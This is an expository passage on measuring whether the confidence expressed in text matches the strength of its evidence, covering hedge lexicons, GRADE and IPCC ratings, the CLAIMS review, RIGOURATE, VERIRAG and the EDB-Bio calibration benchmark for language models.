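A rating of 4 out of 6 is not a probability. The best-known attempt to tie words to probabilities comes from Sherman Kent, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency. His office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia in 1951. Kent had meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay he proposed a fixed scale, in which "almost certain" would mean 93% (give or take about 6 points), "probable" 75% (12 points), "chances about even" 50% (10 points), "probably not" 30% (10 points) and "almost certainly not" 7% (5 points).

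Kent's scale is a writing guide for analysts. A scorer can't use it to interpret documents by people who have never heard of it, which make up nearly all of a training corpus. For those documents, the scorer needs to know how readers understand the words that express confidence.

Earlier work on language models mostly relied on one dataset of 18 phrases that about 120 people had rated. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. They had four language models write answers to factual questions at five levels of confidence, took 10,000 of these answers, and paid five people to rate each from 0 to 100. They kept 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. Some of the discarded ratings were mistakes, such as a 100 for a refusal to answer. But they kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for their confidence level,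 so a careful reader who takes "probably" to mean 50% could be excluded if most others take it to mean 75%. The published scores therefore understate how much readers disagree.

Tao and colleagues used these ratings to train a small model that scores how confident a sentence sounds. Its typical error was about 7 points out of 100, against about 14 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt, and it took 1.3 seconds on a benchmark that took GPT-5 about eleven minutes. That difference in speed might determine which one is practical for a large corpus. Part of the advantage in accuracy presumably comes from training on these particular raters' conventions, but not all of it can, because a version trained without any human ratings still had an error of only about 9 points. Both versions were trained on short sentences written by language models and may do worse on a long article by a person.

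The alternative is to ask a large model to rate the expressed confidence each time. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) introduced a numeric "decisiveness" score produced this way, which distinguishes between hedged answers that a yes-or-no label would treat as the same. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) prompted a model to estimate how probable the statement is from the writer's perspective, given the hedging words. The model ranked phrases sensibly, with "almost certain" near the top and "highly unlikely" near the bottom.

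When a corpus scorer asks a model how probable a statement is, the model's own estimate of whether the claim is true may affect the answer. If the model rates a flatly stated claim as false and therefore scores the sentence as less confident, c moves toward q and the score misses part of the overstatement.

### One phrase worked through

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) guard against this risk and also capture how much ratings vary, which a single number can't show. For each hedging phrase, a language model writes 20 sentences that contain it, starting from statements nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small language models then rate each sentence three times for how confident it sounds, and are told to ignore what they know about the subject. Yeh and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to the resulting ratings, of which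 there are up to 180 per phrase.

A Beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β). The sum α + β, called the concentration, is larger when the ratings lie closer together. If the ratings have mean m and variance v, one simple way to fit the curve is to set

α + β = m(1 − m)/v − 1, with α = m(α + β).

Suppose that five readers rate "The filter probably lowers lead" at 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 (these ratings are invented). Their mean is 0.70 and their variance 0.00625, so the concentration is 0.21/0.00625 − 1 = 32.6, with α about 22.8 and β about 9.8. The same readers rate "I believe the filter lowers lead" at 0.40, 0.55, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, because some hear conviction in "I believe" and others hear doubt. The mean is again 0.70, but the variance is 0.05 and the concentration only 3.2. (Yeh and colleagues use this method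 to score whole responses. For the phrases in the lexicon they use maximum likelihood, which can give somewhat different parameters.)

A table with one number per phrase would treat the two sentences as identical. Their scores differ when the scorer averages the squared distance over readers, because that average is (m − q)² + v, where v is the variance among readers. If q is 0.70, the penalty is about 0.006 for "probably" and 0.05 for "I believe", although both are right on average. Some penalty for vagueness seems fair, since the vague sentence leaves readers with very different beliefs about the filter. It is fair only if v reflects how people read, and in this lexicon v comes from three language models. The models' scores have a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings that Tao and colleagues collected. But Yeh and colleagues put human ratings of sample phrases from that work into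 the prompt, which must have raised the correlation, and the correlation is for the central scores, not the spread.

### Sentences that the methods misread

In most prose, unmarked sentences far outnumber hedged ones. Pei and Jurgens cite an earlier corpus in which annotators labelled 87% of the text very certain. A word list gives an unmarked sentence a score of 0, which doesn't indicate its probability, while Yeh and colleagues instruct their models to score it close to 100. That instruction relies on a disputed philosophical view of what an unmarked sentence conveys. If the evidence supports a claim at 0.80, reading the unmarked sentence as 0.99 gives a squared distance of 0.036, and reading it as 0.85 gives 0.0025. On a page of fifty unmarked statements, this choice will affect the result more than the scoring of any hedge.

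Statements of ignorance cause a related problem. "There is not enough evidence to say whether the filter works" is firm about the evidence but non-committal about the filter. A firm statement that information is insufficient should score near 100 under the prompt that Yeh and colleagues use, but Tao and colleagues told their raters to give 0 to any refusal to answer. Each rule suits its purpose, but a scorer trained on both datasets without correcting for the difference would learn from contradictory labels. Its designers need to decide which claim it rates before it measures confidence.

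People also hedge to be polite. A referee who writes "The authors might perhaps wish to check their meters" may be certain that the meters are broken, but a word list would find two hedges. A language model can often recognize such an obvious courtesy. It has less evidence when a junior researcher writes "we would tentatively suggest" about a result she considers settled, because people express modesty and real doubt in the same words.

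Counting markers in quoted text can attribute the quoted person's confidence to the writer. If a reporter writes that the manufacturer calls the filter "absolutely proven" and then adds that no independent test exists, the booster is the manufacturer's. Quoted text was rare in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's material, so they didn't try to remove it. It is common in news, interviews and court reports, where a corpus scorer would have to work out who is speaking before counting markers.

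### Fields, languages and sections of a paper

Conventions for hedging differ between groups of writers who may be equally careful. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) reviews several comparisons, most based on one or a few journals. Researchers have found more hedging in English than in Malay papers on education, and more in German than in Chinese papers on applied linguistics. Hedging words also became rarer in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021, according to a count across 2,652 articles. A scorer with one fixed standard would rate the Chinese papers as more confident than the German ones even if both groups of writers had equally good evidence and believed their results equally.

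Comparing each document with others in the same language and field corrects for differences in convention, but it also removes real differences in confidence between languages and fields. If a whole field overclaims, its typical paper will be rated as normal.

Thelwall's own study compares fields and sections within papers. He took up to 5,000 articles from each of eight journals of the publisher MDPI and gave the full texts to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. In one prompt, he asked the model whether the article used hedges and boosters, and how strong its claims were overall, from 1 to 10. By the model's ratings, claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. Nearly all articles used hedges, except in *Electronics* and the mathematics journal *Fractal and Fractional*, where proofs may leave less to hedge.

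With a second prompt, the model named the article's main result and then rated how strongly the author claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. About 14,000 articles had all three scores. The discussion had the lowest average in six of the eight journals. The abstract had the highest average in some journals, such as *Healthcare* and *Molecules*, and the conclusions had the highest in others. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections had similar scores.

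These results rest on a single model and a single publisher. Thelwall did not compare the model's ratings with human ones, because he wanted to know how language models would read the papers. The ratings may therefore differ from human ratings and may reflect any bias the model has about hedged text. The model was also given the whole article when it rated each section, so it could have rated discussions lower partly because it associates discussions with caution. Ruling that out would require giving it each section separately, without its heading.

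Even so, the finding is plausible, and it is a problem for any scorer that reads only part of a document. Many corpora contain abstracts without their papers. The same author would seem more confident in such a corpus than in one with full texts, and a reader couldn't tell from either score whether the abstract overstated the result or the discussion understated it.

### From claims to a document score

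Scoring a corpus requires a value for each document, usually calculated by averaging. Abu Ahmad and colleagues averaged the estimator's sentence scores over each model's 200-word paragraphs. On a scale from 1 to 6, the averages for all 18 models fell between 4.75 and 4.91. The averages were close partly because the models were writing the same kind of text, but averaging would hide large differences in any case. In an article of fifty sentences, changing the main conclusion from a cautious 3 to a fully certain 6 raises the average by only 0.06.

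Averaging confidence before comparing it with the evidence can hide errors. Suppose a writer expresses 0.9 confidence in a claim where the evidence supports 0.5, and 0.5 in another where it supports 0.9. Her average confidence and the average support are both 0.7, so her confidence appears fully warranted, even though she is off by 0.4 on each claim. Confidence therefore has to be compared with the evidence one claim at a time, and the document score should be based only on the sizes of those gaps.

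Averaging those gaps to score a whole document lets a long list of safe facts dilute one reckless thesis. Using only the largest gap avoids this but penalises long documents. If the measurement wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, independently of one another, a sound document with ten claims has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with a hundred has an 87% chance. A middle course, suggested by Thelwall's prompt, is to identify the main result and rate that. This suits research papers, but a travel guide or a forum thread may have no main result, and errors about side effects in a medical leaflet matter even if its main claim is sound.

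Weighting claims by their importance would be better than any of these, though someone has to supply the weights. A program could estimate the weights from how often the text repeats a claim or whether the claim appears in the title. Both are easy to compute but can mislead, because advertisers repeat their weakest claims and someone other than the author often writes the headline.

The scorer must also recognise when several sentences concern the same claim. Suppose an abstract says "the filter lowers lead", the discussion says "the filter may lower lead", and the last paragraph says that all twelve homes were on one street. A method that scores sentences separately will find a bold claim, a cautious claim and a fact about homes. A reader who finishes the article combines them into one qualified claim, but a reader who stops at the abstract sees only the bold one. Scoring only the strongest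 version protects the reader who stops early, but it gives the author no credit for a limitation stated in full later. The choice is even harder for a training corpus, because developers often split long documents, and the piece with the bold claim may not include the qualification.

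## Can the strength of the evidence stand in for the truth?

A scorer that cannot find out whether a claim is true can still rate the strength of the evidence and of the wording, then score the gap between them. If s is the confidence the evidence supports and c is the confidence the text expresses, the gap is c − s. The text overstates the claim if the gap is positive and hedges too much if it is negative.

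This gap directly measures whether confidence is warranted, but it is only a proxy for calibration. The proxy works only if well-supported claims turn out true more often than poorly supported ones. Either way, someone has to turn a set of studies into a value for s. There are written rules for doing this in medicine and climate science.

### Rules for rating a body of evidence

Many medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which sorts the evidence about an outcome into four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. The starting level depends on the type of study. In *Effects of Exercise-Based Pulmonary Rehabilitation in Patients with Long COVID*, which applies GRADE, randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then look for five kinds of weakness. *Quadriceps, hamstring and patella tendon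 autografts for primary anterior cruciate ligament reconstruction*, a review of knee surgery, describes lowering the rating by one level for a serious weakness and by two for a very serious one. Evidence from randomised trials with two serious weaknesses therefore drops from high to low.

| Reason to lower the rating | How it might apply to the filter (invented) |
|---|---|
| **Risk of bias** | The firm that sells the filter chose which homes to test. |
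| **Inconsistency** | Lead fell in some towns and rose in others, and nobody can explain why. |
| **Indirectness** | All the homes are on one street, but the claim covers tap water in general. |
| **Imprecision** | With so few homes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 2% to 70%. |
| **Publication bias** | Firms whose filters failed may never have released their results. |

Observational evidence can also gain levels if the effect is large, if a higher dose produces a larger effect, or if the known confounders (other differences between the groups) would have made the effect look smaller.

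If the engineers only measured lead before and after fitting the filter in twelve homes, their evidence starts with a rating of low, and indirectness alone lowers it to very low. A randomised trial in four thousand homes across thirty towns starts at high and stays there unless reviewers find a serious flaw.

To calculate a gap, the scorer also needs a rule for which wording is allowed at each level of certainty. The rule might allow "lowers" for high certainty, "probably lowers" for moderate, "may lower" for low, and only "it is unclear whether" for very low. Under that rule, the flat claim about twelve homes is three levels too strong, and the cautious passage, with its "suggest" and "may", is one level too strong, although most readers would probably accept it. The size of the gap depends on how the designers pair wording with evidence, which GRADE's rules for downgrading don't specify.

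Designers also have to check which claim a GRADE level is about. According to *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, high certainty means being very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and very low certainty means that it is probably substantially different. Trials might leave little doubt that the filter lowers lead but leave the size of the reduction very uncertain. A scorer that applied the same GRADE level to "the filter lowers lead" and "the filter lowers lead by 40%" would then judge the first sentence too harshly.

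Part of a GRADE rating can be calculated with a formula. *Dietary Patterns Associated With Anti-inflammatory Effects*, a review of earlier reviews, used an algorithm to rate evidence when the earlier reviewers had not reported a GRADE level. The algorithm counts downgrades on four criteria. One author did the rating and another checked it. The counting is easy to automate, but a person or a model still has to judge much of what goes into it, such as how badly a study is biased.

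GRADE is built around trials and observational studies, so it suits questions about treatments better than questions about, say, ice sheets. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a broader scheme. Under its guidance note (IPCC, 2018), authors should base their confidence in a finding on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far the evidence and experts agree. Evidence can include theory, models and expert judgment as well as data. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high.

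Confidence rises with both ratings, but author teams often set the final level by expert judgment that outsiders could not easily repeat. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the panel's language, points out that the labels are also a specialised vocabulary. A scorer can't assume that a blogger who writes "high confidence" has followed the same procedure.

### The CLAIMS review

Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018) measured the gap by hand for health research in the CLAIMS review, *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles shared*. They worked down a list of the news stories about health studies that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, until they had 50 studies covered by 64 stories. Each study compared an exposure, such as drinking coffee, with a health outcome.

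The team recruited 21 volunteers, mostly doctoral students, with training in how to infer causes from data. Two of them, chosen at random, independently reviewed each study and its news coverage. A third read both reviews and wrote the final one. Reviewers rated the strength of causal inference on a five-point scale from very low to very high. They compared each study with an ideal randomised trial whose results would apply to the whole relevant population, even if nobody could run such a trial. They separately rated the causal language as weak, moderate or strong, then said whether it was too weak, about right or too strong for the inference.

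By these ratings, 70% of the studies had low or very low strength of inference and only 6% had high or very high strength. Seven of the 50 were randomised trials. The most common severe problems were confounders the researchers hadn't dealt with and results that might not apply to other people. Yet half of the studies used moderate or strong causal language, as did 83% of the news stories.

Reviewers judged the language too strong in 34% of the studies and 48% of the news stories. The paper's abstract presents the 48% as a comparison with the strength of the evidence, but its results section describes a comparison with the language of the study. *There is a large disparity between what people see in social media* (Haber, Breskin and colleagues, 2018), the team's own summary, also describes a comparison with the study's language. If the news stories were compared with the studies' language,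 a story could pass by repeating a claim that the researchers had already overstated.

As a check, Haber and colleagues also calculated the gap from the reviewers' separate ratings of inference and language. This raised the share of overstated studies to 42% and of overstated news stories to 67%. The reviewers and articles were the same, so the difference comes from the method. To calculate the gap, the team had to assume which points on a three-point scale for language matched which points on a five-point scale for evidence. The calculation also probably compared news stories with the study's evidence instead of its wording. Any single percentage of overstated documents that a corpus scorer reports will depend on the same choices.

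In these ratings, the news story's causal language was stronger than its study's in 55% of cases, equally strong in 39% and weaker in only 6% (four stories).

Agreement between the two independent reviewers was modest. They chose the same point for strength of inference in 58% of cases and for the study's language in 47%, although the language scale had only three points. Random ratings in the same proportions as the final ratings would have matched about 38% of the time on either scale. So the reviewers agreed more about the strength of the evidence than about how strongly the claims were worded, even though the wording was there on the page.

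The sample doesn't represent health research or journalism as a whole, because people may share bold claims more readily than cautious ones. The method is also too slow for rating a corpus. Each review took three to six hours, so at three reviews per study, each study took 9 to 18 hours of skilled work.

### Wording that implies a cause

The disagreement about language led to a larger study, *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022), which collected 1,170 articles on studies without random assignment from 18 leading medical and epidemiology journals. In each abstract, reviewers found the sentence linking the exposure to the outcome and rated how strongly it implied causation. They rated 13.8% of these sentences as having no causal implication, 34.2% as weak, 33.2% as moderate and 18.7% as strong.

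Haber and colleagues found that the linking word was "associate" in 45.7% of abstracts and "cause" in fewer than 1%. Researchers use "associate" in observational studies to avoid claiming a cause, but 26 of 47 reviewers thought the word had at least some causal implication on its own, and the reviewers found some in 79% of the sentences that used it. The independent reviewers agreed poorly about sentences in abstracts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29. Haber and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the language, since their reviewers had training, written guidance and a shared forum for discussing hard cases.

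About a third of the abstracts also recommended an action. In 44.5% of these, the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the linking sentence did. For example, an article might say that water filters "were associated with" lower lead levels and then advise every household to install one, which makes sense only if the filters reduce lead. A scorer that rated only the finding would miss this overstatement, so it should also compare the strength of the recommendation with the strength of the evidence.

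The team also looked at 105 randomised trials, which can support causal claims much better. The most common linking word was again "associate". Some of those researchers may have claimed less than their design allowed, and a scorer that checks only for overstatement would miss this.

It takes much less work to infer the strength of evidence from the type of study and then search for causal words. Silicon Canals, a news site, reports a count of this kind for cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one moment and so can seldom show what caused what. Causal language appeared in 54.4% of abstracts from journals above the median rank and 43.3% from those below it, so a journal's prestige would be a poor substitute for rating the evidence. The type of study was also hard to identify. Two of the researchers read a sample from prestigious journals and found that only 68% of the articles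 were strictly cross-sectional, so a scorer using this method would have assumed the wrong type of study for the rest.

### RIGOURATE's overstatement score

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole comparison for machine-learning papers by judging whether claims in the abstract and introduction go beyond the evidence in the rest of the paper. The researchers built its training data from 872 papers submitted to the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and from those papers' public peer reviews.

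The first step is to find the claims. A program splits the abstract and introduction into sentences, and eight language models classify each sentence, by majority vote, as either one of the paper's own contributions or only background. This produced 10,641 claims, and a manual check of 200 sentences found that the models were right more than 98% of the time.

Next, the models receive the numbered sentences of the paper's main text and list the numbers of those that give evidence for the claim, leaving out any that only repeat it. Five of the eight models can read images, and these also judge the figures. In a manual check of 100 pairs of claim and evidence, the models were right in over 91% of cases.

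Each model then gives the claim an overstatement score from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), with a short explanation. It does this once from the paper alone and again with each peer review added, because reviewers often point out missing experiments or overly general conclusions. Adding a review raised the score by only 0.028 on average. For the claims used in testing, James and colleagues averaged all these scores into one label.

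Two people with doctoral-level expertise checked the labels by each rating 30 sets of claims and evidence from 1 to 5. Their agreement with the automated scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.62. That is encouraging, but 30 sets are few compared with 10,641 claims, and they don't show whether the labels are equally reliable for every kind of claim.

The team then fine-tuned smaller models to predict the labels. They measured success with the concordance correlation, which is 1 when predictions equal the labels exactly and falls if they are scattered or consistently too high or low. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.323 before fine-tuning, 0.529 after fine-tuning on text, and 0.578 when figures and tables were added as images. GPT-5-mini and a 34-billion-parameter open model tied for the best score without fine-tuning, 0.493. A fairly small model can therefore learn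 the task, which matters if it has to read millions of documents.

These results depend on the model receiving the right evidence. In a separate test, the best fine-tuned retrieval model found only 48% of the supporting passages in its top 20 results. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, since claims in the test set had about 23 supporting passages or images on average, more than 20 results can hold. But a scorer that misses the key experiment will rate a sound claim as overstated, so concordance may be lower in a complete system, which has to find its own evidence.

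### The rewording test

James and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned model responds to wording by writing variants of one claim from a published paper while keeping the evidence the same. The paper is about embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Its measurements and plots indicate that training moves the embeddings toward the origin, where every number is zero.

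| Wording (abridged) | Overstatement score |
|---|---|
| "Our observations suggest" that the movement is "one of several dynamics" | 0.10 |
| "We find" that the space "is directed towards the origin" | 0.20 |
| There is "a consistent inward movement", which "clarifies under-represented regions" | 0.60 |
| "We formally prove" that embeddings "converge at the origin" | 0.85 |

The scores are in the right order. The evidence contains no formal proof, which is the model's explanation for the last score. In its explanation for the third, the problems are the words "consistent" and "clarifies" and the lack of direct support in the data for the part about under-represented regions.

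Still, the variants differ in more than confidence. The third adds an effect that the experiments didn't measure, and the last claims a different kind of support. So the score combines excess certainty, excess scope and false descriptions of the method. That's useful for catching overstatement, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean there are too few hedges.

The test also can't show that the model used the evidence. A program that had learned only to give "formally prove" a high score for overconfidence and "suggest" a low one could produce the same four scores. Telling the two apart requires keeping the sentence fixed and changing the evidence. "The filter lowers lead" should score high when the evidence is a trial in twelve homes and low when it is a trial in four thousand. "We formally prove" should score low in a paper that contains the proof. A designer should also check whether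 a language model can make such judgments before trusting any score of this kind.

A scorer meant to reward writers who "assert when they may" also needs to detect understatement, but RIGOURATE's scale runs only from well stated to overstated. A writer who put "our observations suggest" before a theorem with a complete proof would get close to 0, the best possible score. Used to filter training text, the scale would favour timid writing. The remedy is to record whether a claim is too strong or too weak for its evidence, as CLAIMS did by letting reviewers answer "too weak", and to collect examples of needless hedging to train the model on.

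### Combining several studies

RIGOURATE judges a paper by its own evidence, but a claim about filters may rest on a dozen studies of unequal quality. *VERIRAG* (Mohole, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine such studies. The system estimates whether a medical claim is valid by checking it against a collection of papers. It doesn't rate the claim's wording, but its evidence score could still be a starting point for s.

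A language model first applies up to eleven checks to each paper. Four concern the data, such as whether the sample represents the population in the claim. Seven concern the analysis, such as whether the researchers justified the sample size or adjusted for confounders. A pass counts as 1, an uncertain result as 0.5 and a fail as 0, and the paper's quality score is the average over the checks that apply to that type of study.

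The system then reduces the weight of papers that repeat what it has already read. It compares each passage with the earlier passages and records the highest similarity in wording. The average over a paper's passages is its redundancy, and the paper contributes

quality × (1 − redundancy).

Let F be the total contribution of the papers for the claim and A the total of those against it. When no paper is neutral, the score simplifies to

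(F + λ) / (F + A + 2λ),

where λ is a small constant that keeps the score away from 0 and 1. Neutral papers lower it.

In an invented example, λ is 0.1 and there are three papers on the filter. The first supports the claim and has quality 0.8. The second also supports it and has the same quality, but is 90% redundant because it mostly repeats the first. The third opposes the claim and has quality 0.6. Then F is 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.88, A is 0.6, and the score is 0.98/1.68, or about 0.58. Without the correction for redundancy, F would be 1.6 and the score 0.71, so the near copy would make the claim look noticeably stronger.

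But similar wording is an imperfect sign of shared evidence. Two journalists who describe the same trial in their own words would count almost as two sources, while two independent laboratories that follow the same reporting template would count for less than two. In Mohole and colleagues' test, removing the correction for similar wording lowered accuracy only slightly. They think this is because their curated collection had little overlap, and they expect the correction to matter more in a large uncurated one.

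The formula also responds more to the balance of evidence than to its amount. With the same λ, a single poor study of quality 0.2 with no opposing evidence gives 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. A scorer that used this as s would allow quite a confident statement based on twelve homes. Hume's subtraction had the opposite fault of ignoring the ratio. VERIRAG guards against bold conclusions partly by setting an acceptance threshold for each claim, based on how specific and testable the claim is and what standard of evidence it requires. A larger λ would also help by keeping the score near 0.5 until more evidence accumulates.

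Mohole and colleagues tested VERIRAG on 100 claims, using four successively later collections of evidence. Its macro F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.65, 10 to 14 points above the best competing system each time. But the claims came mostly from retracted papers, and invalid claims outnumbered valid ones by about twenty to one. A program that rejected every claim would have scored about 0.49, higher than every competing system on the first two collections. VERIRAG beat that score, but the test included only about five valid claims, so its ability to recognise good evidence remains largely unproven.

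### Pages without evidence, and pages with chosen evidence

Most of the methods so far assume that a document presents its evidence, but a mechanic's forum post, a recipe or an encyclopedia entry may cite nothing. If the scorer treats missing evidence as weak evidence, they will all look overconfident. It's better to record that the page offers no evidence and leave s blank. The scorer can then search for outside evidence, as VERIRAG does, or decline to rate the page. Searching will help with a claim about boiling points but do little for a mechanic's observation about one model of gearbox, because it's possible that nobody has studied it.

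The evidence on a page can be selective. A supplement seller might cite the three trials that favoured the product and leave out the nine that didn't. If the seller's claims matched those three trials, a system that only compares claims with evidence on the same page would find no mismatch. James and colleagues say that their system judges whether claims match the evidence presented, not their wider scientific correctness. The CLAIMS reviewers also read only the published article. They didn't check data or calculations or test for cherry-picking, and they expected this to make the studies look stronger than they were.

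One of VERIRAG's eleven checks addresses the problem by testing whether a paper accurately represents earlier work, including findings that contradict its own. A model can do this reliably only if it has information about the earlier work. Searching for opposing studies is a stronger remedy, because each good one adds to A and lowers the score. Neither method will find unpublished trials. Under GRADE, reviewers lower the rating when they suspect such trials exist, but a model could imitate this only by guessing how often results in the field go unpublished.

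Citations can also be false, because the cited study doesn't exist or found something else. A scorer can catch this by looking up the source and comparing, as the CLAIMS reviewers did for the news stories. They found that 58% of the stories had misreported the study's question, results, intervention or population. Checking sources takes much more computing than reading the document alone, and many sources are behind paywalls. A scorer could check a random sample of citations in each document, or only those that support its main claim.

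Even a paper's honest description of its own results can mislead an automated audit. VERIRAG accepted a claim that low oxygen causes inflammation in "all" types of arterial plaque, "as seen in Figure 2B". It relied on the text's description of the figure, but the figure showed no statistically significant effect in early plaques. James and colleagues' models improved when they were given the figures, which suggests a partial remedy. Many of VERIRAG's checks also test whether a paper mentions something, such as how it handled missing data. These checks will pass a careless team that adds the expected sentence and fail a careful team that wrote before the reporting rule existed.

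### Evidence from the right date

A scorer that looks for evidence outside the document has to stop its search at the date the author wrote. Mohole and colleagues show how this could work. For each of their four collections, they recorded which papers belonged to each stage of the evidence and gave the system only that stage's papers. The same claim can then have a different s at each stage.

The method requires a date for every document and every piece of evidence. Web pages often have no date, or show the date of their last redesign. A language model used as the judge may also have been trained on later findings, so they could affect its judgment even if the later papers are hidden. Mohole and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether a model's judgment is based on the evidence provided or on its training.

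Even with a date limit, the scorer can't see private evidence, such as the engineer's unpublished test records. If she mentions the records without showing them, the scorer could give her some credit. But it would have to decide how much, and any seller can claim to have private test results.

### Labels made by models

A scorer trained on model-made labels also learns the models' mistakes. In RIGOURATE, the same eight models produced both the training and test labels. The rise from 0.323 to 0.578 therefore shows that Qwen3-VL-8B learned to predict the panel's labels, but not necessarily to judge evidence better. James and colleagues found that removing any one model hardly changed the average scores. This rules out one model dominating the result, but it would not detect a bias shared by all eight, such as giving too much weight to fluent prose.

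VERIRAG has less human checking at this step. To test the audit of individual papers, Mohole and colleagues had two other language models evaluate the results for half the data. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.63. Two healthcare experts validated which claims were true, but that doesn't show whether each paper had adequately controlled for confounders.

James and colleagues used peer reviews to bring some human judgment into the labels, but the two studies led by Haber show that human ratings are a limited remedy. In the first study, trained reviewers spent hours on each article and still gave a study's language the same rating less than half of the time. A model can't be expected to match one reviewer's rating more closely than a second reviewer does, unless it learns the first reviewer's habits.

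A designer could instead collect several independent ratings for each claim and record both their average and their spread. The scorer can safely learn from the label when raters agree that a claim goes well beyond its evidence, as they presumably would for "formally prove" without a proof. If raters disagree over whether "associated with" is too strong, a small gap between the claim and its evidence means little, and the scorer should leave the document's rank unchanged.

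## Can a language model judge how strong the evidence is?

Nobody can read the evidence in millions of documents, so a language model has to judge how strong it is. RIGOURATE's fine-tuned model learned to predict the ratings of eight other models, but models can agree with one another and still misjudge evidence. A stricter test is to give a model some evidence about a claim, record the probability it assigns, and compare that with whether the claim turned out to be true.

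### The EDB-Bio benchmark

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a test of this kind, EDB-Bio, from published biology experiments. Each case starts with a hypothesis that someone has directly tested, for example that the drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in SNU-1, a line of cancer cells. The model sees results from up to 16 other experiments, but not from the one that tested the hypothesis, and has to give the probability that the hidden result supports it.

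The encorafenib case had six other results. The drug had lowered the gene's activity in a line of lung cells and raised it by a similar amount in a line of skin cells. A different drug had shown no significant effect in SNU-1, and the remaining three results were unrelated. The hidden experiment supported the hypothesis, but the other six results gave a careful reader little reason to change her initial belief much.

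EDB-Bio has 96,000 such hypotheses for training models and 6,000 for testing them, split equally among three fields: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need in order to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Half of the hypotheses in each field are supported, so a program that always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25.

In July 2026, Igoe and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and found that both had some ability to tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen supported hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.737 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.752, where guessing gives 0.5. But their Brier scores, for which lower is better, were 0.288 and 0.277, both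 worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 0.5. The confidence intervals for both scores lie wholly above 0.25, so Igoe and colleagues understate the result when they describe the scores as not significantly better than that constant answer.

A model can rank hypotheses well and still get a poor Brier score if its probabilities are on the wrong scale. A model that gave 0.2 to every supported hypothesis and 0.1 to every unsupported one would rank them perfectly, but its Brier score would be 0.325. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had a milder form of this problem, with probabilities that were mostly too low. To measure the effect, the researchers replaced each model's log-odds (explained below) with a × log-odds + b, fitting a and b on half of the cases in each field and applying them to the other half. The Brier scores improved to 0.206 and 0.200, while the ranking hardly changed,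 so most of the shortfall in the Brier scores came from the scale. But fitting a and b requires known outcomes from the same field, which a corpus scorer usually lacks.

The benchmark's design may explain part of the problem. Only about 9% of measurements in the drug data show a significant change, and in the data on cancer cthe growth of a given cell line depends on a given gene about 10% of the time. But Igoe and colleagues selected cases so that half would be supported. A model that has learned how rarely a drug affects a particular gene, and hasn't been told about the selection, has good reason to start from a low probability. Telling models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration modestly but made their ranking worse. In the third field, where the source is a catalogue of mostly positive findings, Claude Opus 5 beat the constant with a Brier score of 0.202.

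The low scores therefore show that a model can have trouble finding the right base rate (the share of claims of a given kind that are true) without help, not that these models misread experiments. A corpus scorer would need a suitable base rate for every kind of claim it scores.

### Weight of evidence

The probability a model gives after reading some evidence also depends on what it believed beforehand. To isolate the effect of the evidence, Igoe and colleagues use a measure from the statistician I. J. Good called the weight of evidence, which is the change in the log-odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. In units called decibans, the weight is

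w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before).

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.2 that a filter lowers lead, then raises it to 0.5 after reading that lead fell in twelve homes. The odds have risen from 0.25 to 1, a factor of 4, so the model gave the result a weight of about 6 decibans. A second model that began at 0.8 would give the result the same weight by moving to 0.94, because its odds would rise from 4 to about 16. The first model moved by 30 percentage points and the second by 14, but both treated the result as four times as likely if the filter works as if it doesn't.

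This makes the measure useful for judging whether confidence is warranted, because two readers who disagree about filters in general can still agree on how much the evidence from twelve homes should count. But the measure alone doesn't determine how confident a writer can justifiably be, since that also depends on how probable the claim was before the evidence.

Igoe and colleagues checked the size of the models' updates against outcomes. For 768 of the test hypotheses, they revealed the results one at a time and recorded each model's probability before the first result and after every later one. If a model was right to multiply the odds of some hypotheses by four after reading one result, the odds that those hypotheses are supported should be four times as high as for hypotheses that started at the same probability and hardly moved. The researchers summarised this comparison across updates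 of all sizes as a slope, β. A slope of 1 means that the updates were the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means that they were too large.

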